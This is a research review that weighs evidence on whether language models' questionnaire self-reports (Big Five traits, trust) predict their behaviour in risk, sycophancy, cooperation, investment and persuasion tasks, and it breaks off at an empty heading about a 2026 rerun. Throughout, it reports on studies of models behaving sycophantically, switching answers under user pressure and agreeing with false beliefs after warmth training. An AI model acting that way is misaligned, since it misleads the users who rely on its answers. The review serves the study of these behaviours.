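If fine-tuning teaches models to give approved answers, instruct models should describe themselves as more agreeable than the base models they came from, and those descriptions should predict their behaviour poorly. Han and colleagues (2026) tested both predictions on 18 models in *The Personality Illusion*. They gave questionnaires to six base models and their instruct versions, compared the scores of 12 instruct models with their behaviour in several tasks, and then told models to be agreeable to see what changed. They concluded that models sound as if they have a coherent personality, but that their self-descriptions do not reliably predict their behaviour.

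### What fine-tuning did to the scores

Han and colleagues had the models rate Big Five items from 1 to 5 and fill in a questionnaire on self-regulation, the ability to control impulses and keep to a plan. They collected 27 outputs for each item, varying the temperature and using three plain system prompts, one of them empty. After fine-tuning, the models reported more openness, more agreeableness and less neuroticism, all changes in the direction that people approve of. Agreeableness rose by about half a standard deviation.

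Scores also varied less from run to run after fine-tuning, and the researchers concluded that fine-tuning stabilises a model's traits. But the fall in variability was not significant for agreeableness, the trait that includes trust (p = .54, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large more than half the time). Six pairs of models are too few to show that the variability of agreeableness scores stayed the same, but the result does not support the claim that fine-tuning made them steadier.

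The comparison is good evidence that fine-tuning contributes to agreeable scores. A base model and its instruct version share the same pretraining, so the difference in their scores must come from later training or from how the researchers asked the questions. Zierahn and colleagues compared a much larger collection of base and instruct models and also found that fine-tuning moved scores in the approved direction.

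The size of the effect is harder to interpret. A model that picked evenly among the five ratings would average 3 on every trait, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that base models spread their answers to census questions almost evenly. A base model's score may therefore reflect the lack of any self-description rather than a less agreeable one. The prompts also differed. The one for base models ended with "My rating is" so that a program that only continues text would produce a number, while instruct models had their own prompt. Some difference in prompts is hard to avoid, but it could account for part of the gap.

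Fine-tuning also strengthened the correlations between traits. Openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness rose and fell together, while neuroticism moved the other way. Han and colleagues point out that people's scores show a similar pattern. However, a single preference for socially approved answers would also produce this pattern, and it explains the result at least as well as the idea that fine-tuning gives a model a human-like personality.

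### Whether the scores predicted behaviour

The 12 instruct models then did tasks that yielded five measures of behaviour:

- **Risk-taking.** The model said how many of 32 face-down cards it would turn over. Good cards earned points, while a bad card cost points and ended the game.
- **Stereotyping.** The model assigned words such as "peace" and "hostile" to one of two social groups.
- **Overconfidence.** The model answered a factual question in one word and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The researchers compared its confidence with its accuracy.
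- **Inconsistency.** The model saw its own answer again and gave a second confidence rating, which could differ from the first.
- **Sycophancy**, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The model answered yes or no to a moral dilemma, then faced the same dilemma with a user arguing for the opposite answer. The score was how often it switched.

Psychologists have studied how the Big Five traits relate to each of these behaviours in people. Agreeable people, for example, tend to take fewer risks and flatter more. For each model, Han and colleagues checked whether each trait was related to each behaviour in the same direction as in people. Their alignment score is the percentage of these relationships that matched the direction found in people, so a model whose self-reports were unrelated to its behaviour would score about 50.

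About 24 per cent of the links between self-reports and behaviour were statistically significant, and only 52 per cent of those had the expected direction. If self-reports and behaviour were unrelated, about 5 per cent of links would pass the usual threshold, so many of these relations may be real, though they don't resemble those found in humans. However, repeated runs of one model under similar settings are not independent observations, and treating them as independent would make too many links look significant.

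Agreeableness did best of the six traits, with 62 per cent of its links in the expected direction, or 75 per cent of the significant ones. Among individual models, GPT-4o reached 68 per cent and Qwen3 235B, a large open model from Alibaba, reached 82 per cent.

Even a model as consistent as a person would not be expected to score 100 per cent. If a trait and a behaviour truly correlate at 0.10, a sample of 27 runs would show the right direction about 69 per cent of the time, rising to about 84 per cent for a true correlation of 0.20. In people, broad traits rarely correlate with a specific behaviour above 0.20, so a model with human-like consistency might score between 70 and 85 per cent. GPT-4o falls just short of that range and Qwen3 235B is inside it. Qwen3's result is probably partly luck, as it is the best of 12. Its traits are also likely to vary together, so its links provide fewer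 independent tests than their number suggests.

Size made a large difference for agreeableness. Han and colleagues estimated how strongly self-reported agreeableness predicted each behaviour in smaller and larger models:

| Behaviour | Direction in people | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Lower | −0.13 | −2.15 |
| Stereotyping | Lower | −0.04 | 0.01 |
| Inconsistency | Lower | 1.18 | −7.62* |
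| Overconfidence | Lower | 2.88 | −2.18* |
| Sycophancy | Higher | −10.46* | 6.61* |

An asterisk marks p below .01. The behaviours are measured on different scales, so only figures in the same row are comparable. In the larger models, agreeableness was related to four of the five behaviours in the same direction as in people, and three of those relations were clearly significant. In the smaller models it predicted less sycophancy, whereas in people it predicts more. The sycophancy coefficient for all 12 models together was 0.91 and not significant, because the opposite relations in larger and smaller models largely cancelled out. The general claim that self-reports rarely predict behaviour therefore fits small models better than large ones. Today's leading models are stronger than any of the 12, and Han and colleagues left out reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before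 they answer.

Another weakness of the correlations is that they come mostly from differences between runs of the same model. A model with a firm disposition varies little from run to run, so a weak correlation among its runs doesn't show that the disposition is missing.

Some tasks also probably did not measure what their names suggest. The card prompt included an instruction to maximise points, so a cautious answer may come from arithmetic rather than a dislike of risk. In the sycophancy task, the model had to pick the more ethical choice, and a considerate assistant could well stick to its view. Developers may train for that combination of kindness and firmness. If so, an agreeable model that resists pressure is behaving consistently, even though an agreeable person would typically give in.

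None of the tasks tested trust or cooperation by having a model rely on a partner, share money or choose between its own gain and a group's. Agreeableness covers trust, so the results give some reason to doubt trust scores, but they cannot show that these scores fail to predict behaviour in a trust game. In a later paper, Kocielnik and colleagues, from the same group, acknowledge that the earlier work relied on broad traits and gave the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations.

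### Telling a model to be agreeable

The last experiment added a persona prompt to some runs, such as "You are a character who is agreeable, supportive, compassionate." Han and colleagues then tried to predict from a model's scores whether a given run had included the persona. Self-reported agreeableness strongly predicted it, with a coefficient of 3.95, so each additional standard deviation of agreeableness multiplied the odds that the persona was present by about 52. Sycophancy had almost no predictive value, with a coefficient of 0.03 (p = .67), which multiplies the odds by only 1.03.

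The questionnaire was an easier test than the sycophancy task. The persona prompt contained words such as "cooperative" and "compassionate", and the questionnaire asked the model whether it had such qualities, so a model could pass by repeating the prompt. To show the effect in the sycophancy task, it had to infer that an agreeable character would give up a moral judgement when a user disagreed, which is not obvious. The sycophancy result also depended on the persona's wording. Across three phrasings, the coefficient ranged from −0.05 to 0.32, and at least one phrasing had a highly significant effect.

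A larger experiment did find a link between questionnaire scores and behaviour. Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, wrote 275 characters, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and had 13 small open models play each of them. The model first rated its character on 40 agreeableness items, ten of them about trust, and then responded to 4,950 messages in which a user stated an opinion and invited agreement. In nine of the 13 models, characters rated more agreeable agreed with users significantly more often, and the correlation reached 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B.

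Yet most characters were less sycophantic than the same model with no character. Llama 3.1 8B agreed with users 36 per cent of the time as an ordinary assistant and 5 per cent on average when playing a character. This may explain much of the disagreement between the two studies, because Han and colleagues compared an agreeable character with the plain assistant, while Shah and colleagues compared characters with each other. If playing any character reduces sycophancy but a character's agreeableness increases it, the two effects can cancel out in the first comparison and still leave a strong correlation between agreeableness and sycophancy in the second.

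As with other persona prompts, though, the high correlations show how consistently a model plays a character, not that it has a disposition. A correlation can also be high when the characters behave only slightly differently. In OLMo 3 7B it was 0.85, but the characters' rates of agreement had a standard deviation of only five percentage points. A program classified the responses by matching keywords, which may miss polite disagreement. In GPT-OSS 20B, the largest of the 13 models, more agreeable characters were less sycophantic.

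### Whether fine-tuning changes only what models say

Han and colleagues suggest that current alignment methods shape a model's outputs but not its dispositions. Their data can't settle this, because they measured self-reports before and after fine-tuning but ran the behavioural tasks only on the fine-tuned instruct models. Behaviour may therefore have changed as much as the scores did.

Other experiments have measured behaviour before and after training. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five instruct models, including GPT-4o, to respond more warmly. For the training data, they took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the content and factual accuracy unchanged. The original and warm versions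 of each model then answered questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

The warm models' error rates were on average 7.4 percentage points higher than those of the original models, which ranged from 4 to 35 per cent depending on the task. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question, and to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. The training material taught a friendlier manner and was meant to keep the facts unchanged, but it also made the models more likely to agree with false statements.

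To check whether any fine-tuning would raise error rates, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, blunt style. The changes in error rate ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so something in the warm replies, not the additional training itself, caused the warm models' extra errors. The warm models also kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on one test.

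When the researchers asked for warmth in a system prompt instead, the effects were smaller and less consistent. An instruction to be agreeable may change behaviour very little, while training towards the same quality changes it a good deal, so the failure of the prompt in the persona experiment is weak evidence of what fine-tuning can do.

The warmth experiment did not include a questionnaire for the models. It shows that training a model to sound warm can change its behaviour, but not that a self-report would have revealed the change. It also measured sycophancy on questions with right answers, whereas Han and colleagues used moral dilemmas.

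### Cooperation before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning seems to push cooperative behaviour in the opposite direction from agreeableness scores. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested seven families of open models as base models, after training on example conversations, and after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played one another for 200 rounds in seven games, including a public goods game and a trust game with one trustor and two trustees.

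When models could see the last 40 rounds, models from both fine-tuning stages cooperated less on average than base models in all six two-option games. The difference was largest in a three-player version of the prisoner's dilemma, where each player could pay to benefit the other two. Base models paid about 54 per cent of the time, compared with about 14 per cent after training on example conversations and about 10 per cent after the last stage. Extending the visible history from two rounds to 40 lowered cooperation by 1 point in base models, 8 points after training on example conversations and 11 points after the last stage.

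In that version of the prisoner's dilemma, base models cooperated 53 to 54 per cent of the time regardless of the payoffs, as they would if they chose almost at random. Some of the fall in cooperation may therefore reflect models learning to respond to the rules rather than losing a cooperative habit. Base models did respond to payoffs in a game where one volunteer is enough to benefit everyone, and their rate of volunteering fell from 81 to 70 per cent as the cost of volunteering rose. Playing against copies also magnifies differences between models, because the partner responds to each earlier refusal to cooperate.

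Base models may have had no firm answer in either the questionnaires or the repeated games until fine-tuning gave them one. Fine-tuned models described themselves as agreeable but often played selfishly when they played repeatedly for points. However, Liu and colleagues did not give their models a personality questionnaire, so this contrast rests on two separate sets of experiments.

The effect of the later stage of fine-tuning also depended on the situation. In a single round of the public goods game with no history, models that had been through this stage contributed 8.6 percentage points more often than models trained only on examples, but in repeated play with a long history they contributed 0.8 points less often. The results varied widely between model families, but they suggest that a one-off game can make fine-tuning look more favourable to cooperation than a long interaction does.

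When instruct models lean towards cooperation, particular words may be the cause. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) measured which move the instruct version of Llama-3-8B favoured after each of its 32 layers in a prisoner's dilemma. Its probability of cooperating rose to 0.95 just before the last layer, which cut it to 0.39. The pull towards cooperation disappeared when neutral labels replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect", so it looks more like a reaction to vocabulary than a disposition to cooperate. The study tested only instruct models, so it cannot show whether fine-tuning created the pull.

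Commercial instruct models also differ far more in behaviour than their questionnaire scores would suggest. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports cooperation rates from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Differences between companies explained more of the variation in cooperation and trust than model size, generation or reasoning ability did. Models barely differed in the Big Five scores that Zierahn and colleagues collected. The two studies used different models and measures, but a questionnaire on which most models score alike cannot distinguish models that cooperate at such different rates. The differences between companies suggest that training is the cause, but companies also choose different pretraining text, so fine-tuning may not be solely responsible.

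Developers can also train models to make particular choices. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on moral preferences. In trust games, it averaged 0.99 for investing and 0.88 for repaying trust, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its play was largely consistent with its stated beliefs.

Behaviour and stated expectations don't always change together. *Social Priors* (2026) trained models on either prosocial or antisocial material and then had them play a trust game. When the models had no record of the partner's past behaviour, the prosocial ones generally expected more money back than the antisocial ones and sent more to unfamiliar people. The exception was OLMo, which sent an unfamiliar person $3.40 after prosocial training and $1.10 after antisocial training, compared with $2.30 before either, but expected slightly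 less back after prosocial training ($12.60) than after antisocial training ($13.20). Its stated expectations alone would have wrongly suggested that the antisocial version would send more.

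## Trust between copies of a model, measured by questionnaire, investment and persuasion

In *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2026) gave each model a partner to trust, which the tasks in *The Personality Illusion* did not. They measured trust in three ways: a questionnaire about the partner, decisions about money, and whether the model changed its answer when the partner argued against it. The models tested, in July 2025, were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, all now old. They concluded that asking models about their trust in each other can be misleading, because stated trust was either weakly or negatively related to the other two measures.

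Each model interacted with a copy of itself. One copy, the trustee, tried to win the trust of the other, the trustor, and the researchers scored the trustor's answers. They did not tell the trustor that its partner was a copy. The trustee's messages were formatted like a human user's, and only the system prompts, described below, identified the partner as a language model. The results therefore show how a model treats a friendly stranger, not whether it favors copies of itself.

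### Building trust

One method was small talk. The researchers told the trustee to build rapport but gave the trustor no instructions, and each side then sent three messages. In the eight versions, the trustee might ask questions, joke, give compliments or offer help.

In another method, the researchers placed one of six prewritten dialogues in the conversation as if the trustor had written its half. In three of them, the partners shared a past as podcast makers, gaming friends, or therapist and client. In the other three, they were getting acquainted and talked about their backgrounds, interests or the news.

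The last method was a system prompt with no conversation. Four of the five prompts described a relationship, such as deep trust in a colleague or learning from a mentor. The fifth read only "You are talking to another LLM." The researchers also combined each of the five with small talk, which brought the total to 24 ways of building trust.

None of the 24 gave the trustor real evidence that its partner was reliable. Small talk shows friendliness, and the scripts and prompts described relationships that never existed.

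### The three measures

The questionnaire adapted a scale that the psychologist John Rempel and colleagues developed in the 1980s for couples and other close relationships. Its 18 items are divided equally among dependability, predictability and faith, meaning confidence that the partner will stay supportive whatever happens. Half the items are reverse-keyed. The researchers reworded them so that the partner asks the trustor about itself, as in "Do I behave in a consistent manner?", and the trustor answers from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

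Every score is the change from a control answer, which the model gives to the same question in a new conversation with no system prompt. One faith item asks whether the trustor feels secure in new situations because it knows the partner will never let it down. An answer *y* converts to (*y* − 1)/6, so if the control answer is 4 and the answer after small talk is 6, they convert to 50 and 83.3 per cent, and the score is a gain of 33.3 percentage points. (The preprint's formula divides by 7, but its reported control values fit only division by 6.) If the control answer is already 7, the maximum, trust-building can only leave the answer unchanged or lower it.

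For the investment measure, the researchers wrote 12 questions and asked each with budgets of $10, $1,000 and $100,000. The questions include versions of the trust game, loans at 10 per cent interest and a prisoner's dilemma. The score is the share of the budget the model hands over, or 1 for a cooperative choice and 0 for an uncooperative one.

At least four of the 12 questions don't require trust. Two ask the player to give away or divide money, as in the dictator game. In two others, both players pay into a project that multiplies the money and splits it equally. When the multiplier is five, each dollar invested returns $2.50 to the investor whatever the partner does, so a completely selfish player would invest everything. When it is two, each dollar returns exactly one dollar, so investing costs nothing.

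For the persuasion measure, the trustor first chose between two answers to a question. Another copy, given that answer, wrote an argument for the other one. The trustor read the argument, commented on it and answered again, scoring 1 if it switched and 0 otherwise. The argument for a given question and model was identical under all 24 ways of building trust, so its quality cannot explain differences in results between them. The questions comprised 434 debatable yes-or-no questions, such as whether the Moon has an atmosphere, and 1,225 about which of two politicians or other public figures had done more good.

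### What trust-building changed

The table shows the average change from the control scores in percentage points, calculated from the published results for all three models together.

| Measure | Small talk | Prewritten dialogue | System prompt | Prompt and small talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependability | −0.6 | 0.8 | −1.9 | 0.7 |
| Faith | 10.5 | 8.8 | 3.3 | 10.0 |
| Predictability | 4.9 | 4.3 | 1.5 | 3.8 |
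| Investment, $10 | 6.9 | 9.0 | 11.1 | 8.3 |
| Investment, $1,000 | −2.9 | 4.5 | 10.0 | −0.2 |
| Investment, $100,000 | −1.4 | −2.6 | 7.8 | −5.3 |
| Persuasion, yes-or-no questions | 17.1 | 13.0 | 11.9 | 21.0 |
| Persuasion, public figures | 7.8 | 4.0 | 8.5 | 11.6 |

The rise in faith came from GPT-4o and Gemini, while DeepSeek's questionnaire answers hardly changed. The models answered most dependability items neutrally both before and after. The control scores were between 33 and 61 per cent, so a rise of 10 points usually left a model only moderately trusting, although Buyl and colleagues describe the models as readily reporting high trust.

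Even without trust-building, models tended to invest less as the stakes rose, but only GPT-4o did so steadily. It invested 58 per cent of the budget at $10, 42 per cent at $1,000 and 33 per cent at $100,000. Gemini invested 75, 65 and 75 per cent at the same stakes. DeepSeek fell from 79 to 71 per cent, a drop that would result if just one of its 12 answers changed from investing the whole budget to investing nothing.

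Trust-building mostly raised Gemini's investment and made little difference to GPT-4o's. At the higher stakes it lowered DeepSeek's, which the researchers take as a sign that rapport was causing distrust. A simpler possible explanation is that the chat made DeepSeek's choices more random, which would lower an average that started close to the maximum. For example, a model that invests everything in nine games and nothing in three averages 75 per cent. If an irrelevant chat made it choose between everything and nothing by tossing a coin in four of the 12 games, its average would fall to about 67 per cent without any distrust.

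The researchers also conclude that models do not trust a partner more just because they know it is another AI. This fits the persuasion results, where the prompt that mentioned only another LLM added about one point, but not the investment results. There, the same prompt raised investment by 12.5 points at $10 and 11.7 at $1,000, nearly as much as the prompt describing deep trust (15.3 and 12.2). Perhaps an assistant is reluctant to offer money to a human user, but less so once it knows the user is a program.

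Persuasion gave the clearest result. Each of the four methods made the models switch answers more often on both sets of questions. Small talk worked about equally well whether the trustee joked, sympathised or had no instructions on how to build rapport.

### The rank correlations

To compare the measures, the researchers ranked the 24 ways of building trust by their effect on each. The gaming-friends script, for example, raised faith the most (15.7 points) but came last for persuasion on public figures, where it lowered the score by 0.2 points. A rank correlation is 1 if two measures give the same order and −1 if they give exactly opposite orders. With *n* items and no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between an item's two ranks.

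| Measures compared | Rank correlations |
|---|---|
| The three questionnaire scales with one another | 0.34 to 0.64 |
| The three investment budgets with one another | 0.18 to 0.52 |
| The two persuasion sets with each other | 0.88 |
| Questionnaire with investment | −0.54 to −0.04 |
| Questionnaire with persuasion | −0.34 to 0.13 |
| Investment with persuasion | −0.26 to −0.04 |

Twenty of the 21 correlations between different types of measure are negative. The strongest are −0.54, between faith and investment at $1,000, and −0.42, between predictability and the same investment score. Buyl and colleagues compare this with people, whose trust measures also agree weakly.

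That comparison is loose because the human correlations compare people, while these compare ways of building trust. The design resembles giving the same three people 24 pep talks and checking whether the talks that make them claim more trust also make them invest more. It cannot show whether a model that reports more trust than other models also invests more, and a negative result is compatible with each model having a stable disposition.

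The negative correlations are also weaker evidence than they look. With 24 data points, a correlation must reach about 0.40 to be statistically significant. Only two of the 21 do, and about one would by chance. The agreement within the investment measure, which the researchers call highly consistent, is significant for only one of its three pairs. Each investment score is based on 36 answers (12 from each model), so changing one answer from nothing to the full budget moves the score by 2.8 points. At $10, the effects of all 24 methods lie between 2.8 and 15.3 points, so a few answers determine the ranking.

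Much of the strongest correlation arises because system prompts without small talk raised investment a good deal and faith only slightly, while small talk did the reverse. Excluding these five system prompts shrinks the correlation between faith and investment at $1,000 from −0.54 to about −0.23, which is not significant. Faith also rose in GPT-4o and Gemini, whereas investment fell mainly in DeepSeek, so averages over models can be negatively related even if no single model both claimed more trust and invested less.

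Statements and actions agree better when they concern the same subject. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, had pairs of models debate moral dilemmas and safety questions for ten rounds, then tested both their opinions and their choices in related tasks. GPT-5 changed 54.7 per cent of its stated opinions and 40.6 per cent of its choices, while Claude Sonnet 4 changed 24.9 per cent of its opinions and 40.0 per cent of its choices. Faith in a partner's lasting support and willingness to invest $1,000 are much less closely related than those opinions and choices, so unreliable self-reports may not explain some of the mismatch between them.

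### Whether stated trust is sycophancy

Buyl and colleagues suggest that stated trust comes mainly from sycophancy, which they broaden to "social cues and sycophancy" in the published version. The questionnaire invites polite answers because the partner itself asks whether the trustor has faith in it.

But sycophancy alone should have raised scores on all three scales. Dependability barely moved, and the models often answered that they did not know how the partner would act. The version of small talk in which the trustee gave compliments raised faith by only 6.5 points, the smallest rise of the eight, although differences this small could be chance.

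The prewritten dialogues suggest a different explanation. As the prompt account predicts, the model seems to have answered in line with the relationship described in the conversation, including warm remarks that the researchers had written on its behalf. The three scripts about partners with a shared past raised faith by an average of 12.0 points and dependability by 4.2, while the three about new acquaintances raised faith by 5.6 and lowered dependability by 2.5. The therapy script, in which the trustor thanks its partner for patience and help, produced the largest gains in dependability and predictability of all 24 methods. This pattern is only suggestive because there were just three scripts of each kind.

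A direct test would change who sees the answer. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) did this with factual questions and four recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5. A user suggested a wrong answer, and the researchers told the model either that the user would see its reply or that only an independent grader would. The suggestion swayed the models by a similar amount in both conditions. Seeking the user's approval therefore explains little of this deference, though a habit learned from seeking approval in training could still operate when the user won't see the reply. The models in the trust experiment were never given the questionnaire privately, and answers about a partner's character may depend more on the audience than answers about facts.

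Sycophancy also has trouble explaining the correlations. If a single tendency to please lay behind all three measures, the methods that strengthened it should have raised stated trust, generosity and agreement together. Sycophancy could instead be several habits, and *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) gives some support for this. By adding particular patterns to models' internal activity, the researchers could make a model agree with false claims more often while hardly changing how much it praised the user, or praise the user more while hardly changing how often it agreed. But if these habits are independent, sycophancy fits almost any pattern of results, and calling stated trust sycophantic explains much less. Sycophantic responses are also hard to distinguish from related behaviour, as Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophancy Claims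 about Language Models*.

### Whether being persuaded is trust

A good argument can change a person's mind regardless of who makes it, so the persuasion measure keeps the argument fixed and counts only the extra changes that follow trust-building. But some of the system prompts came close to instructing the trustor to change its mind. One described it as "open to persuasion", and the mentor prompt instructed it to approach the conversation with humility and a desire to grow. The mentor prompt raised persuasion by 20.0 points on the yes-or-no questions and 17.1 on public figures, while stated dependability fell by 8.3. The model may only have been following an instruction to be open-minded, in which case the rise in persuasion is not evidence that it considered its partner dependable.

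Small talk contained no such instruction to the trustor and still raised persuasion by 17.1 points on the yes-or-no questions, but the researchers did not test small talk without an argument. Any change of answer counts as persuasion, so the score would also rise if friendly chat alone made a model's answers to debatable questions less steady. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, found that earlier conversation can affect how often a model agrees with the user, even when that conversation doesn't come from the user. When models gave personal advice, artificial conversations made Llama 4 Scout 15 per cent more likely to side with the user and Gemini 2.5 Pro 9 per cent more likely. GPT-5.1 did not change significantly even with two weeks of a user's real conversations, so newer models may also respond less to small talk.

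The content of the conversation may affect persuasion more than its warmth does. Scripts about new acquaintances raised persuasion on the yes-or-no questions by 15.8 points, compared with 10.1 for scripts about partners with a shared past, even though the shared-past scripts produced higher scores on the questionnaire. In the acquaintance scripts, the trustor praises balanced views, different perspectives or thoughtful conversation. A model that has apparently just said such things might well give more weight to a counterargument without trusting its partner more.

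How easily a model gives way also depends heavily on the type of question. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) had users push eight current models towards a particular answer over three turns. The models gave in on 1.3 per cent of well-established facts and endorsed 77.0 per cent of personal choices. The style of pressure, from emotional appeals to claims of authority, made little difference. Most questions in the trust experiment have no answer a model could easily check, so the experiment's persuasion rates probably overstate how far a friendly partner could move a model on settled facts.

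Persuasion is even harder to compare between models. In the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggested answer 21 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78 per cent. When the suggestion came from a source described as reliable, the rates were 27 and 98 per cent. Opus usually kept its answer whoever made the suggestion, so its low rate with users is not evidence that it particularly distrusts them. The trust experiment adds another difficulty because each model faced arguments written by its own copy. Before any trust-building, GPT-4o switched its answer on 77.6 per cent of the yes-or-no questions and DeepSeek on 36.3 per cent, but this may be because GPT-4o wrote better arguments.

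These objections weaken the claim that stated and actual trust are opposed, but not the more practical finding that three messages of small talk from a partner with no record of reliability made these models considerably easier to persuade. The questionnaire was a poor guide to which conversations had the largest effect, as its correlations with persuasion ranged from −0.34 to 0.13. The samples are too small to rule out a modest positive relation, but the questionnaire would have been little help to a developer looking for risky conversations, whether or not persuasion counts as trust.

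### Trust based on a track record

A partner's past conduct gives better grounds for trust than small talk does. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) tested whether models respond to past conduct in a game where four agents must assemble a four-part password to escape. Three agents run on the model being tested, and the fourth follows a script. Each agent knows its own part of the password and can pay a coin to check another part. An agent that submits a wrong password dies, but if no agent submits a password, the game eliminates one at random. An agent that checks less is therefore relying more on the others to be right. Chen compared each model with a version of itself that had no memory of earlier games, which separates trust in proven partners from a general reluctance to spend coins.

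When the scripted partner was always right, four of the six models checked far less than their memoryless versions. Claude Opus 4.6 made 1.3 checks per game instead of 4.9, and GPT-5.1 made 0.4 instead of 2.8. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly differed, with 5.7 instead of 6.2. After the partner made a mistake in the first game, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed more of their checks at that partner, while the two Claude models spread theirs across the whole team. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the same total number of checks with or without that early mistake (2.2 per game), but after two mistakes in a row it concentrated on the partner that made them.

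Chen ran only five series of games per model with the reliable partner, and the total includes checks on all teammates, not just the scripted one. The measure still has an advantage over investment questions with imaginary money, because in the game each check uses up coins and each unchecked error can be fatal. Chen did not give the models a trust questionnaire, so we don't know whether their stated trust would have followed the partner's record as their checking did.

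## Stated trust in human experts and algorithms, compared with bets on them

People often choose a human forecaster over a statistical model that predicts better. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people bet on either a person's forecasts or a model's, on questions such as how well business students would do. Those who had seen the model's past forecasts were less willing to bet on it, even when those forecasts had been more accurate than the person's.

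*Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) adapted this experiment for language models and added trust ratings. The ratings and bets both concern trust in a kind of source, not in a particular partner such as another copy of the model. In mid-2024, most of the models tested rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms but bet on the algorithms, often when the algorithm had the worse record. When the researchers repeated the ratings and bets with newer models in January 2026, the pattern had disappeared.

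### The ratings

The 2024 experiments used eight models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families. For 27 tasks, such as piloting a plane, diagnosing a disease and recommending music, each model rated from 1 to 100 how much it would trust a human expert and an algorithm. The prompt listed the tasks together and included no information about how well either source performed. The researchers collected 100 sets of ratings from each model.

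On average, every model reported more trust in the human than in the algorithm, by between 5.1 points (Claude 3 Sonnet) and 30.7 points (Llama 3 8B). The paper's text attributes the 30.7-point gap to Llama 3 70B, but its averages for smaller and larger models fit only the 8B version. The gap averaged 21.2 points in the smaller models and 15.7 in the larger ones, although the larger GPT model had a slightly wider gap than the smaller one. Five of the eight models reported more trust in the human on all 27 tasks.

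Nearly all the tasks came from *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (Castelo, Lehmann and Bos, 2019), where human participants favoured the human expert over the algorithm on 77 per cent of them. People trusted algorithms less when a task seemed subjective, and making it seem more objective raised their trust. The gap between trust in humans and trust in algorithms tended to be widest on the same tasks for models as for people, especially in the larger models.

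The comparison was slightly uneven because the human was a named specialist, such as a pilot or a cardiologist, while the other source was just "an algorithm". When Bo and colleagues gave the algorithm a matching speciality, such as autonomous driving, the gap narrowed but remained significant in every model. Calling it an "LLM agent" widened the gap. Liu, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Do large language model outputs exhibit algorithm aversion?* that GPT-3.5 trusted algorithmic tools less when a decision had a human-centred objective and more when it had a machine-centred one. A model's rating therefore depends a good deal on how the prompt describes the algorithm and the task.

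### The bets

Bo and colleagues used six of the tasks for the bets. They showed the model ten past predictions by the human expert, ten by the algorithm, and what happened in each case. The model then had to bet an imaginary $100 on which of them would get the next prediction right. One source was 90 per cent accurate and the other 50 per cent. In the paper's sample prompt, the weaker source is right six times out of ten, so these percentages may be average rates rather than exact counts. Each model made 200 bets per task.

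The human had the better record in half the trials and the algorithm in the other half, so a model that always backed the better record would bet on each half the time. A lopsided split therefore shows that something other than the records affected the bets. An even split does not prove good judgement, because a model that ignored the records and guessed would also produce one.

The models bet on the algorithm more often than on the human expert. They chose the algorithm 69.9 per cent of the time when predicting students' performance and 69.6 per cent when predicting whether offenders would reoffend. The preference was weakest on heart disease, where they chose the algorithm 52.8 per cent of the time and the cardiologist 34.6 per cent, with no preference in the remaining answers.

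The table shows how likely a model was, on a typical task, to bet on whichever had the better record, the human expert or the algorithm. These probabilities are calculated from the paper's regression results. The last two rows come from the 2026 rerun.

| Models | When the human was better | When the algorithm was better |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, 2024 | 31% | 78% |
| Larger, 2024 | 68% | 97% |
| Smaller, 2026 | 93% | 98% |
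| Larger, 2026 | 96% | over 99% |

The smaller 2024 models usually bet on the algorithm, regardless of which source was better. Llama 3 8B backed it in every trial about reoffending. GPT-4 Turbo did not consistently favour the algorithm, and Llama 3.1 8B chose roughly at random.

Bo and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased, and the gap between the columns shrinks with size, from 47 percentage points to 29. But the gap grows when it is measured in odds. The odds of a correct bet were about 8 times as high when the algorithm was better as when the human expert was better in the smaller models, and about 14 times as high in the larger ones. The larger models clearly read the records more accurately, but these figures don't show that the words "algorithm" and "cardiologist" affected them less.

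To check whether the prompt's layout explained the result, the researchers reran two tasks with two algorithms and no human. Overall, the models showed no consistent preference between "Algorithm A" and "Algorithm B". However, the sample prompt begins by saying that "we've built an algorithm" and asked a cardiologist, so a model inclined to please the user might back the user's algorithm. The check does not rule this out, because that inclination would not favour either of two algorithms.

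### The rerun in January 2026

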